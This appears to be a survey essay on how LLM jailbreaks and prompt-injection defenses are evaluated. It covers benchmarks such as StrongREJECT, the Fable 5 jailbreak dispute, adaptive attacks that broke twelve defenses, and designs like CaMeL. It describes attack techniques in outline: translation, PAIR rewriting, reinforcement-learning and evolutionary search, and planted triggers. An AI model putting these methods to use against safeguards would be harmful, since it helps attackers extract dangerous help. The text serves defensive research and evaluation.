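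Many of the published success rates were also too high. Souly and colleagues wrote that most jailbreak papers claimed rates near 100%, and that exaggeration was perhaps more common than not. Their main example was a paper by Yong and colleagues, which reported a 43% success rate on GPT-4 from translating requests into Scots Gaelic and showed the beginning of an answer that seemed to contain dangerous instructions. When Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce the result, the answers were mostly empty or incoherent, and even in full they contained nothing an attacker could use.

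Some of the error came from the test requests. In AdvBench, which Zou and colleagues had introduced, 24 of 520 requests asked for bomb-making instructions, so one weakness could count many times. Other collections contained questions that nobody could answer, such as whether the user had cancer based on symptoms the question never gave. Some questions were not forbidden, and GPT-4 answered them without a jailbreak, so an attack got credit for answers it did nothing to produce.

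The larger problem was that many researchers counted any response except a refusal as a successful jailbreak, even if it was nonsense.

Souly and colleagues built a new benchmark, StrongREJECT, with 313 requests that major developers prohibit. They chose questions with checkable answers that a person could find online within an hour, which also meant that publishing a model's answers would not put anyone in danger. A judge model decides whether the model refused and rates how specific and how convincing its answer is. The score is

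$$\text{score} = (1-\text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific}+\text{convincing}}{2}$$

Here "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and the two ratings run from 0 to 1. An answer rated 0.75 for specificity and 0.25 for convincingness scores 0.5. A refusal scores 0, and so does an answer that is neither specific nor convincing.

To test the judge, Souly and colleagues paid five people to rate answers from four models, one of which had no safety training. They compared the median rating for each of 1,361 answers with the scores from their own judge and from seven other automated methods. The table shows some of the results. Average error is how far a method's scores were, on average, above the human ones on a scale from 0 to 1. Rank agreement is 1 if a method ranks the jailbreaks in the same order as the human raters and −1 if it reverses the order.

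| Scoring method | Average error | Rank agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Search for typical refusal phrases | +0.48 | −0.39 |
| Ask a language model whether the answer is a refusal | +0.35 | −0.29 |
| GPT-4 Judge | +0.21 | 0.16 |
| Judge from the PAIR attack | +0.15 | 0.25 |
| HarmBench classifier | +0.01 | 0.82 |
| StrongREJECT | +0.01 | 0.85 |

The two methods that only looked for refusals tended to rank the less useful jailbreaks higher, which is worse than exaggerating how well jailbreaks work. A researcher who tried many versions of an attack and kept the one with the fewest refusals would therefore often have chosen one that produced bad answers. Souly and colleagues measured rank agreement only on GPT-3.5, so the order might differ on other models.

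Most of the advantage of StrongREJECT's judge comes from recognizing worthless answers. On answers that human raters found at least partly harmful, its scores were off by about 0.2 on average, and the smaller version that researchers can run on their own computers did slightly worse than GPT-4 Judge. Scores from HarmBench, another group's benchmark released at about the same time, matched human ratings almost as well overall.

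Souly and colleagues then scored 37 jailbreaks on newer models. On GPT-4o, only six had an average score above 0.3, and the best reached 0.74, so most of the individual claims were exaggerated. But the model was still easy to jailbreak for someone willing to try them all, because an attacker who could pick the best jailbreak for each request would have averaged 0.95.

### Answers that are convincing but wrong

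Souly and colleagues suspected that jailbreaks also made models less capable. To check this, they applied the same jailbreaks to a model without safety training, which would answer anyway, and to harmless exam questions. In both tests, the jailbreaks that were best at preventing refusals tended to produce worse answers.

*The Jailbreak Tax* (Nikolić, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured the loss more precisely. The quality of an answer to a dangerous question is difficult to judge, and people without the right expertise may get it wrong. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues pointed out that a judge model may lack this expertise too. Evaluators also cannot compare the answer with what the model would have given without safety training, unless the developer provides such a version.

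They avoided both problems by training or instructing models to refuse harmless questions, mostly in mathematics and biology, and then jailbreaking them. Because these questions have known answers, a computer can check the results. If $B$ is the original model's accuracy and $J$ is the jailbroken model's accuracy on the questions it answers, the loss, which they call the jailbreak tax, is

$$\text{jailbreak tax} = \frac{B-J}{B}$$

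In one study, the original version of a Llama model solved 94% of a set of grade-school math problems. With a jailbreak called PAIR, which uses a second language model to rewrite each request, accuracy was about 8%, a relative loss (or "jailbreak tax") of 91%. The largest loss in the study was 92%. Other methods, including one that fills the prompt with examples of a model complying, barely reduced accuracy. This suggests that the model still had the knowledge and that some jailbreaks interfered with its ability to use it.

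Across the eight jailbreaks, Nikolić and colleagues found no clear relation between a jailbreak's success rate and how much it reduced accuracy. Suppose one jailbreak gets answers to 99 of 100 questions and 8% of those answers are right, while another gets answers to only 20 but 90% are right. The first gives the attacker about 8 correct answers and the second gives 18, but a paper that reported only success rates would rank the first far higher.

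The loss of accuracy was smaller on a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. The team reworded math problems to sound harmful so that they would trigger the model's own safeguards. PAIR and a similar method got answers over 99% of the time, but accuracy fell by up to 26%.

Souly and colleagues had named PAIR as one of the few jailbreaks that posed a serious threat. The two studies used different questions, and a rewritten math problem may lose a detail that changes the answer. Nikolić and colleagues tried to prevent this by telling the second model to leave the question unchanged. The scoring probably matters as well, because StrongREJECT's judge rates whether an answer is specific and convincing, and a wrong solution to a math problem can easily be both. StrongREJECT may therefore still overrate some attacks, even though it was designed to correct inflated success rates.

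Tests with harmless questions also have limits, since a model trained for a few hours to refuse mathematics may not respond to those questions as it does to questions about weapons. Nikolić and colleagues asked developers to give researchers access to models without safety training, so that the researchers could measure the loss on actually harmful tasks.

### Whether the Fable 5 finding was a jailbreak

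In June 2026, the definition of a jailbreak mattered to many people besides reviewers. Anthropic had just released Fable 5, a version of its more powerful Mythos 5 model, with safeguards against misuse in areas such as hacking. On June 12, the US government ordered the company to keep both models from all foreign nationals. Tom's Hardware reported that Anthropic withdrew the models for everyone because it could not check its users' nationality.

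The order followed a warning from Amazon, whose researchers had tested Fable 5. *The week that changed AI* (Nolan, 2026) traced the events to a phone call from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy. *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model* (Financial Express), citing Politico, reported that the researchers had used a series of prompts to get cyberattack-related information that the model was supposed to withhold.

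Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the finding a "potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak". The company distinguished this from a universal jailbreak, which would remove the safeguards for a wide range of hacking tasks, and said no tester had found one. It added that the demonstration had turned up only a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without any bypass.

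Katie Moussouris, a security expert who runs Luta Security, went further and denied that it was a bypass at all. Anthropic had shared the research paper with her, and she believed she was the only outside expert who had read it. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she wrote that the researchers had given the model code with known or deliberately planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but did fix it. The researchers then turned its output into scripts that tested the fixes, which took several manual steps. Moussouris considered this the most valuable thing such a model can do for people who defend software.

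News reports did not settle whether there had been a jailbreak. In a photo caption for Kahn (2026), Fortune reported that Moussouris had found the jailbreak easy, even though she had written that there was none. Tom's Hardware reported that in one case the model had written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Such code can be nearly the same as a test of a fix, though it sounds much worse. To check that a repair works, a programmer often has to write something that triggers the original flaw.

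Whether this was a jailbreak depends on what Anthropic had trained the model to refuse. If the rule was against finding security flaws in someone's code, the researchers got around it by asking differently. If the rule covered only requests that looked like preparation for an attack, the model was right to help with a repair, and this was not a jailbreak. StrongREJECT's formula would not have settled the question, because the answers were presumably specific and convincing either way. The dispute was over whether the request should have been forbidden at all, a problem that Souly and colleagues had also found in academic test sets.

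People also disagreed about whether it matters that an attacker could get the same help elsewhere. More than 100 security experts and executives signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls, according to The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible*. In the letter, quoted by CyberScoop, they argued that the models were "not uniquely good" at finding flaws. Nikolić and colleagues had raised a similar point about academic work, where it is often unclear whether an attacker could have found the same information with an internet search. The availability of the same help elsewhere is a good reason to consider a jailbreak less serious, but it doesn't show that the safeguard worked.

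The government lifted the controls on June 30 (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that, according to Tom's Hardware, blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases. Moussouris had predicted that any such repair would make the model less useful to defenders. The 99% figure doesn't show whether she was right, because it doesn't measure how many ordinary requests to fix code the classifier also blocks.

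In its announcement of the model's return, Anthropic described jailbreaks as techniques that bypass a model's safeguards, and called for a shared standard for judging their severity. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic planned to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scoring system. Security researchers already score ordinary software flaws by severity. For a case like Fable 5, the companies would have to agree on how much to lower a jailbreak's score when other models give the same help without a jailbreak.

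## Language-model defenses under stronger tests

Anthropic's 99% figure for Fable 5's new classifier measured how often it blocked one known technique. Someone who had studied the classifier might still have found another way past it. Developers have also tested most published language-model defenses on known attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 of these defenses with methods chosen for each, and bypassed all of them.

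### Four kinds of defense

Some of the 12 defenses add instructions to what the model reads. Spotlighting marks parts of the input so that the model can distinguish the user's request from outside text. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the request after the outside text, in case the model has stopped following it. RPO searches automatically for wording that makes the model refuse harmful requests.

Other defenses train the model on examples of attacks. StruQ and Meta-SecAlign train it to ignore instructions planted in its input data, and Circuit Breakers trains it to resist jailbreaks.

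Filters are separate models that check the main model's input or output and block suspected attacks. Nasr and colleagues tested Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor.

Data Sentinel and MELON rely on something the attacker is not supposed to know. Data Sentinel prompts a model to repeat a secret word while ignoring the suspect text. If the model fails to repeat it, the text has probably changed the model's behavior. MELON runs an agent twice, replacing the user's request with a request for a summary the second time. If the agent takes the same action both times, such as sending an email, the instruction to take that action probably came from the outside text.

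Developers usually tested language-model defenses on a fixed set of prompts that had fooled earlier models. Some also ran a general-purpose attack, such as the 2023 method by Zou and colleagues, with little compute and without adapting it to the defense. AgentDojo, a popular benchmark in which an agent handles email, calendars and payments, comes only with fixed attacks.

### Twelve defenses attacked again

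Like Tramer and colleagues in 2020, Nasr and colleagues chose defenses for variety, so their results can't show how often defenses fail overall. The team included Carlini and Tramer, who had broken many image defenses, and Chawin Sitawarin, who had helped develop StruQ, one of the defenses they tested.

Their automated attacks all repeated the same cycle. A program proposed some inputs, scored how close each came to success, kept the best and used them to propose more. The team used three versions:

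- **Gradient attack.** This was the 2023 method. The team considered such attacks unreliable on text and used it only on RPO.
- **Reinforcement learning.** An attacker model got five tries per session and saw the target's response and a score after each. Training then adjusted its weights to favor what had scored well.
- **Evolutionary search.** One language model rewrote promising earlier attempts, another rated the results from 1 to 10, and the program kept a varied pool of the best. It could query the target up to 800 times per scenario.

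The table gives attack success rates on AgentDojo, where an attack succeeds if the agent carries out the planted instruction. The last column is the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed when not under attack. Meta-SecAlign is a trained version of Llama 3.3, so its figures are for that model. The other figures are for Gemini 2.5 Pro unless the heading names GPT-5 Mini.

| Defense | Fixed attack | Adaptive search | Adaptive search, GPT-5 Mini | Ordinary tasks completed |
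|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 81% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 75% | 72% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 49% | 39% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 56% | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 71% | 58% |
| Meta-SecAlign | 5% | 96% | – | 73% |

The team tested the other four defenses on different benchmarks. Attacks using reinforcement learning succeeded 98% of the time against RPO and every time against Circuit Breakers and StruQ. The attack on Data Sentinel made the model do a task its user had not set, with over 80% accuracy, about as well as with no defense. For most of the 12 defenses, the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

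The fixed attack never succeeded on GPT-5 Mini, with or without a defense. A developer who tested only on that model could have reported perfect security for a defense that did nothing.

Nasr and colleagues concluded that the added instructions made a model no more robust than an undefended one. That fits the Gemini results, but Spotlighting lowered the attack success rate on GPT-5 Mini from 75% to 47%. The test had only 80 scenarios, and results varied a lot between runs, so the difference might shrink in a repeat. PIGuard also helped somewhat, but it nearly halved the number of ordinary tasks that Gemini completed.

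### What a 90% success rate means

Nasr and colleagues warned against comparing the figures across defenses, because the benchmarks and the attackers' goals differed. They also gave the attacker generous resources. The search had access to each filter's confidence that an input was malicious, and the reinforcement-learning attacker was a private model without safety training, which is something few outsiders could get. The team wanted to know whether a defense could be beaten at all, so a defense that takes a day of computing to beat still counts as broken.

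Still, the search rarely needed its full budget. In the scenarios where it succeeded against Gemini, the median number of queries before the first success was 14 for Spotlighting, 20 for MELON and 46 for PIGuard. A determined attacker could make that many attempts, though a system that blocks users after repeated suspicious attempts might stop some attacks.

The number of tries matters just as much when a developer reports its own results. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, cite Anthropic's figures for prompt injection against Claude Opus 4.5 in coding tasks. An adaptive attacker succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, the rates would be

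$$1-0.953^{10} \approx 38\% \qquad\text{and}\qquad 1-0.953^{100} \approx 99\%$$

The actual rate after a hundred attempts is much lower, which suggests that some scenarios were far harder to attack than others. But 4.7% alone greatly understates the risk from someone who keeps trying.

### People against programs

Nasr and colleagues also held a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Its 40 challenges used AgentDojo and covered ten models and five defenses. Participants wrote an injection, watched how the agent responded and tried again, without knowing whether a defense was present. Shorter successful injections earned more points, which encouraged participants to keep refining their attacks.

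On the 29 scenarios that both people and the search program attempted, at least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the program, which had only one run at each, succeeded in 69%. Pooling the results makes people look stronger than they were individually. If 100 people each had a 5% chance in some scenario, at least one would succeed about 99% of the time. Only three people tried all 29 scenarios; the best succeeded in 75%, and the program beat the other two. For a company, though, the pooled result may be more relevant, since many people can attack its product at once.

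Most submissions failed, and the success rates are hard to interpret. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, 28.8% of submissions succeeded without Spotlighting and 43.7% with it. This doesn't prove that Spotlighting made the model weaker, because the people who submitted most often may not have been equally skilled.

A later public contest produced much lower attack success rates. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (He and Zharmagambetov, 2026) reports 272,000 attempts by 464 people against 13 leading models. About 3% of attempts succeeded overall, and every model failed at least some of the time, with rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These are rates per attempt, so they don't contradict a 90% success rate for a program that gets 800 tries.

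The organizers planned to repeat the contest every quarter because fixed benchmarks go out of date. By August 2026 they had held it six times, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). They give each developer the successful attacks on its models and share the full set with the UK and US government institutes that test AI.

### Old faults and new ones

As with image defenses, the main fault is that most developers had not tested against an attacker who adapts. Training on weak attacks and adding a detector had already failed for image classifiers.

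Nasr and colleagues call the state of adaptive testing "strictly *worse*" than it was a decade earlier. That seems too harsh, because Tramer and colleagues had put the share of papers with an adaptive test in the 2017 study of detectors at close to zero, while at least one of the 12 language-model defenses, Data Sentinel, had faced some simple adaptive attacks before publication. But researchers in 2017 did not yet have the guidelines and examples that later defenders could have used.

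Good attacks on language models also need more computation than attacks on image models. The 2023 gradient attack takes 500 steps with 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to optimize a string of 20 tokens (words or pieces of words). AutoAttack's gradient searches take 100 steps each on an image. Developers with little computing power may therefore run a weak attack, and they have no standard test that needs little computation and would reveal the problem.

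An attack program can learn to fool the judge model, or another scoring method, instead of the target, a problem that image researchers mostly avoided. In the StruQ experiments, the attacker raised its score by repeating a string, which showed nothing useful about the defense. Nasr and colleagues therefore checked all their successful attacks by hand. The contest's automatic scoring also made mistakes, so people ruled on participants' appeals.

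A thorough evaluation of a language-model defense needs human attackers as well as automated attacks, and a university group may struggle to pay for them. Tests of defenses for image models could mostly leave human attackers out, because programs were far better than people at finding tiny pixel changes that fool a model.

### How defenders responded

Other researchers had warned of the problem before October 2025. Earlier that year, Zhan and colleagues bypassed each of eight prompt-injection defenses more than half the time, according to *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026).

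In *Meta-SecAlign*, Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) accepted the criticism. The team includes David Wagner, who had earlier helped break image defenses. Their method adds an unrelated instruction to a document and trains the model to prefer the answer that ignores it. An earlier version, SecAlign, always put the instruction at the end, and the model learned to ignore whatever instruction came last, even the user's own. On AgentDojo, SecAlign had an attack success rate of 0%, but it reduced the share of tasks that Llama completed from 59.8% to 6.2%, a loss that the attack success rate alone would not show.

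Meta-SecAlign puts about half of the planted instructions at the beginning. The resulting model completed 84.5% of AgentDojo's tasks, and the fixed attacks succeeded 1.9% of the time. On another benchmark, the fixed attacks succeeded 0.5% of the time, but the 2023 gradient attack succeeded 47.1% of the time. Chen and colleagues write in a 2026 revision that their model "remains vulnerable to strong adaptive attacks", citing the results of Nasr and colleagues.

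Wagner and Chen then worked on two successors. *SecPO* (2026) applies the idea behind Madry's adversarial training to prompt injection. An attacker model proposes several injections for each training example, a judge model picks the one that works best on the current model, and training teaches the model to resist it. This takes 18 hours on 16 advanced chips for a fairly small model. The team also released the resulting injections so that others can train on them with less computation, but doing so again means training on a fixed set.

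The other successor, *SecOPD* (2026), included a strong adaptive test using an attack called PISmith, which succeeded 9.0% of the time against SecOPD and 94.0% against Meta-SecAlign. On AgentDojo, attacks succeeded at nearly equal rates against the two defenses, 4.7% and 5.5%, so that benchmark alone would have shown almost no progress.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* that most defenses check whether a text looks like a known injection, so an attacker can evade them by rewording it. They instead train the agent to check whether its next action follows from the user's request, which the attacker can't change. They also reward their simulated attacker for finding new strategies, because otherwise it keeps repeating one that works. Six adaptive attacks each succeeded less than 10% of the time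 against the finished model.

They had first retested seven older defenses on a small model. On average, the best fixed attack on each defense succeeded 21.7% of the time, and the best adaptive attack succeeded 41.8% of the time. But the fixed attacks ran on 420 cases and the adaptive ones on 40 cases chosen because they were vulnerable, so the choice of cases may explain part of the difference.

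The new results are encouraging, and the tests are better than most earlier ones. However, the defenses' developers ran these tests themselves, as with the published results that were later overturned. Outside researchers don't seem to have published an attack on these defenses yet.

### Restricting what an agent can do

A different approach is to assume that an attacker will sometimes fool the model, and to limit the damage with ordinary program code. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a simple case in which an adaptive attacker tried to extract secrets from a model. Every defense that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter in the application's code, which checked each response before the user saw it, let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. The task is narrow, however, because developers can give the filter the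 secrets to look for in advance.

CaMeL protects an agent's actions. One language model reads only the user's request and writes a short program listing the steps to take. A second reads the untrusted emails or web pages but cannot change those steps, as *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) explains. Code then runs the program, keeps track of where each piece of information came from, and checks this before the agent takes an action. If $u$ is the user's request, $d$ the untrusted data and $P$ the planned steps, the design aims to ensure that

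$$P(u,d) = P(u,d') \quad \text{for all } d, d'$$

If a user asks CaMeL for a summary of today's emails, the plan contains no step that sends a message, so an instruction in an email cannot add one. A reviewer can check this by confirming that the planning model never receives the emails. Making the same claim for a trained model or a filter would require checking every possible email. CaMeL's guarantee, like that of a certified defense, covers only what its threat model includes.

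Nasr and colleagues left CaMeL and similar designs out of their study because injections were certain to fail against them in most of the study's scenarios. That is a sensible reason, but five of the researchers had also helped develop CaMeL, so a test by outsiders would be especially useful.

The guarantee leaves some problems unsolved. If a user says "read this email and add any meeting to my calendar", the email has to influence what the agent does. CaMeL may then ask the user to approve the action, and people who get many such requests may stop reading them. CaMeL also doesn't prevent a planted instruction from producing a misleading summary, and its developers demonstrated two ways information could leak indirectly. In a system with several agents, one agent's output can carry an injection into the instructions that another agent's planning model treats as trusted. CaMeL also completed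 somewhat fewer of AgentDojo's tasks under attack than an undefended agent (77% compared with 84%) and used nearly three times as much text.

Progent, a related defense, checks each action against rules about what the agent may do. A language model writes and updates those rules, and an attacker can target this process. Narisetty and colleagues designed an adaptive attack to do so and tested it on a small model. The average attack success rate was 25.8% without Progent, 4.2% with Progent against a standard attack, and 2.6% with Progent against the adaptive attack.

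Progent withstood the attacks in this test, but the test was weak. The adaptive attack did worse than the standard one, which is a warning sign under the 2019 guidelines. Narisetty and colleagues admit that their attack may have been poor. They work for a company building its own products on this approach, and their paper has not been peer-reviewed. Progent also reduced the share of tasks the agent completed under attack from 45% to 27%.

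*INFUSE* (2026) found less benefit. It adapted simplified versions of Progent and CaMeL's central principle to agents that run commands on a computer, then tested them with five models. In nine of ten comparisons, the attack success rate was not clearly different from the rate without a defense. Meta-SecAlign, by contrast, did reduce the rate. *INFUSE* cautions that the results for the simplified versions may not hold for the full systems. A reviewer can read the rules in defenses like Progent more easily than the weights of a trained model, but still has to check whether those rules forbid the actions an attacker would want.

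## Whether language-model safety research is repeating the cycle

Nasr and colleagues broke 12 language-model defenses in 2025, much as Tramer and colleagues had broken 13 image defenses five years earlier. Some researchers conclude that the field is repeating its old cycle of attacks and defenses on a harder problem. Others think the comparison leaves out what changed once companies had products to protect.

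Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) made the best-known pessimistic case in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*. In 2026, Rando and colleagues published an ICML version with largely the same argument and a blunter title, *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*. The new title goes further than the text, where they accept that newer models may generally be harder to attack.

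### Harder to define, solve and evaluate

Machine unlearning used to be a clearly defined problem. It meant removing the influence of one training example from a model. If $A(D)$ is the model that a developer gets by training on dataset $D$, then unlearning example $x$ should give a model that nobody can distinguish from

$$A(D \setminus \{x\})$$

which is the model trained on everything except $x$. A developer who has 50,000 photographs and must forget one can retrain on the other 49,999, which solves the problem exactly.

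Developers want to remove whole subjects from language models, such as how to make biological weapons, while keeping the models' knowledge of biology. Nobody can list all the texts that contribute to a model's knowledge of such a subject. As Rando and colleagues point out, a model could learn much of the plot of Harry Potter from reviews and Wikipedia without ever seeing the book. Training a second model without the subject, for comparison, is too expensive. Even if a model stops giving an answer, the knowledge may still be in its weights.

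Jailbreaks are their main example of a problem that has become harder to solve. A gradient is a much poorer guide to changing words than to changing pixels, so the search is harder even though there are far fewer possible inputs. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about $10^{90}$ strings of 20 tokens, compared with $10^{3780}$ permitted versions of one small image. The attacker also has no formula for "harmful" and has to optimize a stand-in, such as the probability that the answer begins by agreeing.

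The lack of a good program for finding attacks on text hurts defenders too. Madry's adversarial training works because a program can quickly find a nearly worst-case version of each training image. Language-model developers can't do this as well for text, so they mostly train models on attacks they already know.

Some researchers argue that jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than adversarial images. An image classifier has to recognize guacamole without ever labeling a cat as guacamole, while a language model only has to avoid certain outputs in every context. Rando and colleagues respond that an attacker can split a forbidden request into harmless-looking questions and assemble the answers, which a rule against the complete answer would not stop.

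Evaluation is especially difficult for models that are meant to resist fine-tuning, which is further training on new examples. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can fine-tune it to stop refusing harmful requests, so researchers have tried to build models that resist this. Defending an image classifier against retraining would have been pointless, because an attacker who can retrain it can make it inaccurate. But someone who wants dangerous information from a language model gains nothing by ruining it, so resistance to fine-tuning is worth studying there.

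The tester of such a defense has to search over changes to the weights as well as the input, often in a space with 1,000 times as many dimensions. There are also more settings to get wrong. Three poorly chosen settings made the ensemble diversity defense look strong. Trying five values for each of three settings means testing 125 combinations, and with six settings the number rises to 15,625. Rando and colleagues cite work by Qi and colleagues that broke many of the recent proposals.

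Using a judge model to score answers adds another source of error to evaluations. A developer could run the evaluator's own judge on every answer and block whatever it flags. That defense would get a perfect score even if it let through every harmful answer the judge misses.

### The case for simpler tests

Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) independently reached a similar diagnosis in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*. They blame much of the last decade's slow progress on researchers who chased benchmark numbers without testing rigorously, and they want more research on small problems with clear answers.

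Their reasoning starts from what an attack can measure. Let $\delta^*$ be the most damage that any permitted attack could do to a model. Then

$$\underline{\delta} \le \delta^* \le \overline{\delta}$$

where $\underline{\delta}$ is the damage done by the best attack anyone has found and $\overline{\delta}$ is a limit that someone has proved. For large language models, nobody has a useful proved limit, so everything depends on the attack. The usual check for a faulty image attack, allowing changes of any size, doesn't carry over, because automated attacks on text often fail even without a limit.

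One proposed remedy is to plant a known weakness in a model. The developer trains the model to keep a key secret unless the input contains a hidden trigger, so researchers know that some input will reveal the key. If an attack finds the trigger in 30 of 100 such models, it has missed a known weakness in the other 70. A program can check whether the key appears in the output, so no judge model is needed.

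Schwinn and colleagues also suggest testing one kind of harm at a time, starting with simple ones such as slurs. Some benchmarks combine dangerous requests and copyright violations in a single score. If a developer never trained a model to avoid quoting books, the model then looks less robust, even though it quotes them without any attack.

Proponents of simple tests acknowledge that these tests may drift away from real attacks. People discovered that rewording a request in the past tense could jailbreak many leading models, which automated attacks had not revealed. The history of image classifiers supports the worry, because researchers had a precise problem, with changes to each pixel limited to 8/255, and still couldn't solve it. A precise test makes mistakes easier to find, but it doesn't make the underlying problem easier to solve.

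Schwinn and colleagues also predicted that outsiders, who had broken many image defenses, would rarely break language-model defenses in such numbers because the attacks cost too much. Nasr and colleagues broke 12 only eight months later. The prediction was too pessimistic, but it was right about the cost, which few university groups could afford. Shared software such as *AdversariaLLM*, a toolbox for testing language models released in November 2025, may help with part of that cost.

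### Why deployment could change the cycle

People who reject the comparison can point out that hardly anyone used the image defenses that researchers broke. The defenses' developers could publish another paper, but they had no customers who needed a repair. A company that sells access to a language model has to deal with a jailbreak quickly, and a government may intervene if it doesn't. This gives the company a reason to attack its own defenses, which academic developers usually lacked.

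OpenAI's 2026 system card for GPT-5.6, a public report on the model's safety, describes a search for universal jailbreaks in cybersecurity and other areas. The search used over 700,000 hours of computing on advanced chips. OpenAI tested the best jailbreak on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking switched off, the jailbroken model completed 83.0% of the tasks, compared with 83.6% without the jailbreak, so the attack barely reduced its ability. With the safeguards on, it completed 10.0%, which fell to 0% after OpenAI added more protections.

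Four private organizations also attacked the system for more than a month. OpenAI let them see the monitor's reasoning and how its filters labeled each attempt, which real attackers can't see. This was a harder test than many academic defenses faced. OpenAI reports that it dealt with all the organizations' findings before launch.

A company can also protect a whole service, for example by banning accounts. OpenAI argues that a serious cyberattack takes dozens or hundreds of exchanges with the model. If an attacker has a 95% chance of getting past the safeguards at each of 100 independent steps, the chance of getting past all of them is

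$$0.95^{100} \approx 0.6\%$$

The calculation fails if one jailbreak works at every step, which is why universal jailbreaks matter so much.

Text filters also have an advantage over image detectors because they can analyze the meaning of the request and the answer, while image detectors had to find tiny changes to pixels. Schwinn and colleagues consider this a new opportunity for defenders, although it comes from the same complexity that makes evaluation harder.

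Rando and colleagues also acknowledge that the field may look less successful because it has stopped studying an artificial bound and started on the real problem. That would explain slow progress without blaming bad incentives, and it seems at least partly right.

But repairs alone don't end the cycle. The 0% figure is for one known attack. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested the same system over several rounds and found universal jailbreaks for hacking tasks in every round, often within hours. OpenAI worked on fixing each one, and UK AISI expected to find more like them.

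### How long experts need

The strongest evidence of progress is the time experts need to break newer systems. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 says that the institute's testers found a universal jailbreak for every system they had tested. These jailbreaks reliably extracted forbidden answers, with accuracy close to that of a similar model without safeguards.

Their main comparison covers biological misuse requests on two leading systems released six months apart. An expert took 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known weakness in the first, while the second took more than 7 hours and a new jailbreak. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by a UK AISI researcher, gives further comparisons.

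| What UK AISI compared | Shorter time | Longer time |
|---|---|---|
| Two leading systems released six months apart | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours |
| Latest models from different companies | About 30 minutes | About 5 hours |
| One model, other harmful requests and biological misuse | About 10 minutes | About 5 hours |

The UK government described the first result as a roughly 40-fold improvement "between model generations", which may overstate it. UK AISI did not name the two systems or say that the same company made them, and the second row shows a tenfold difference between companies at about the same time. Part of the 40-fold difference could therefore come from one company being more careful than the other. Two systems are also too few to establish a trend.

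The figure may also understate progress. Testers gain experience and better tools, so a system that takes them seven hours now might have taken them longer a year earlier. UK AISI also expects a novice to need far more time than its experts.

The improvement has mostly come from companies' investment in particular safeguards. UK AISI found almost no relation between a model's capability and its resistance to attacks, with capability explaining only about 10% of the variation in a statistical fit. Models with public weights remain much easier to break, by a factor of about 15 according to Davies, because an attacker can remove their refusals and switch off any filters.

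Hours of expert work are also a poor measure of a defense's strength once a program can search for attacks. In February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated method that produces universal jailbreaks for the best-defended systems. If a program can run overnight without supervision, an attack that once took an expert seven hours may take only a few minutes of a person's time.

No 2026 figure is directly comparable with the earlier ones. The tests of GPT-5.6 concerned hacking, and UK AISI had inside information, so "within hours" doesn't mean that progress has stopped since the seven-hour result. OpenAI says its next major model, GPT-6 Astra, is significantly more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest GPT-5.6 model. The company retested old jailbreaks and ran new automated attacks, but it was assessing its own product.

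### What a cheap test can miss

For *AI Security Leaderboard*, a public leaderboard from the research organization FAR.AI, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) assembled 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly adapted from papers, public code and online forums. They tested current models with 1,000 random combinations and 500 chosen by experts, using requests that covered chemical, biological, nuclear, explosive and cyber threats. They counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than 75% of requests in at least one area.

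| Model, July 2026 | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 chosen by experts | Average cost to find one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

The differences between companies are large, and a newer model isn't always safer. Grok 4.5 no longer had the biological jailbreaks that experts had found in Grok 4.3, but random search found a larger number of universal jailbreaks overall in Grok 4.5 than in Grok 4.3. The leaderboard also can't show whether the two best models improved on their predecessors, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, because those had scored zero too.

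Timm and colleagues deliberately left out attacks that adapt to the target's responses, and call their test a minimum standard. This omission matters for GPT-5.6 Sol, in which UK AISI's testers found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round, while the leaderboard's tests found none. The two results are compatible, since UK AISI had better access and OpenAI had worked on fixing the problems it found before launch. But someone who saw only the leaderboard could easily conclude that the model had no universal jailbreaks, much as readers once trusted image defenses that had survived only old attacks.

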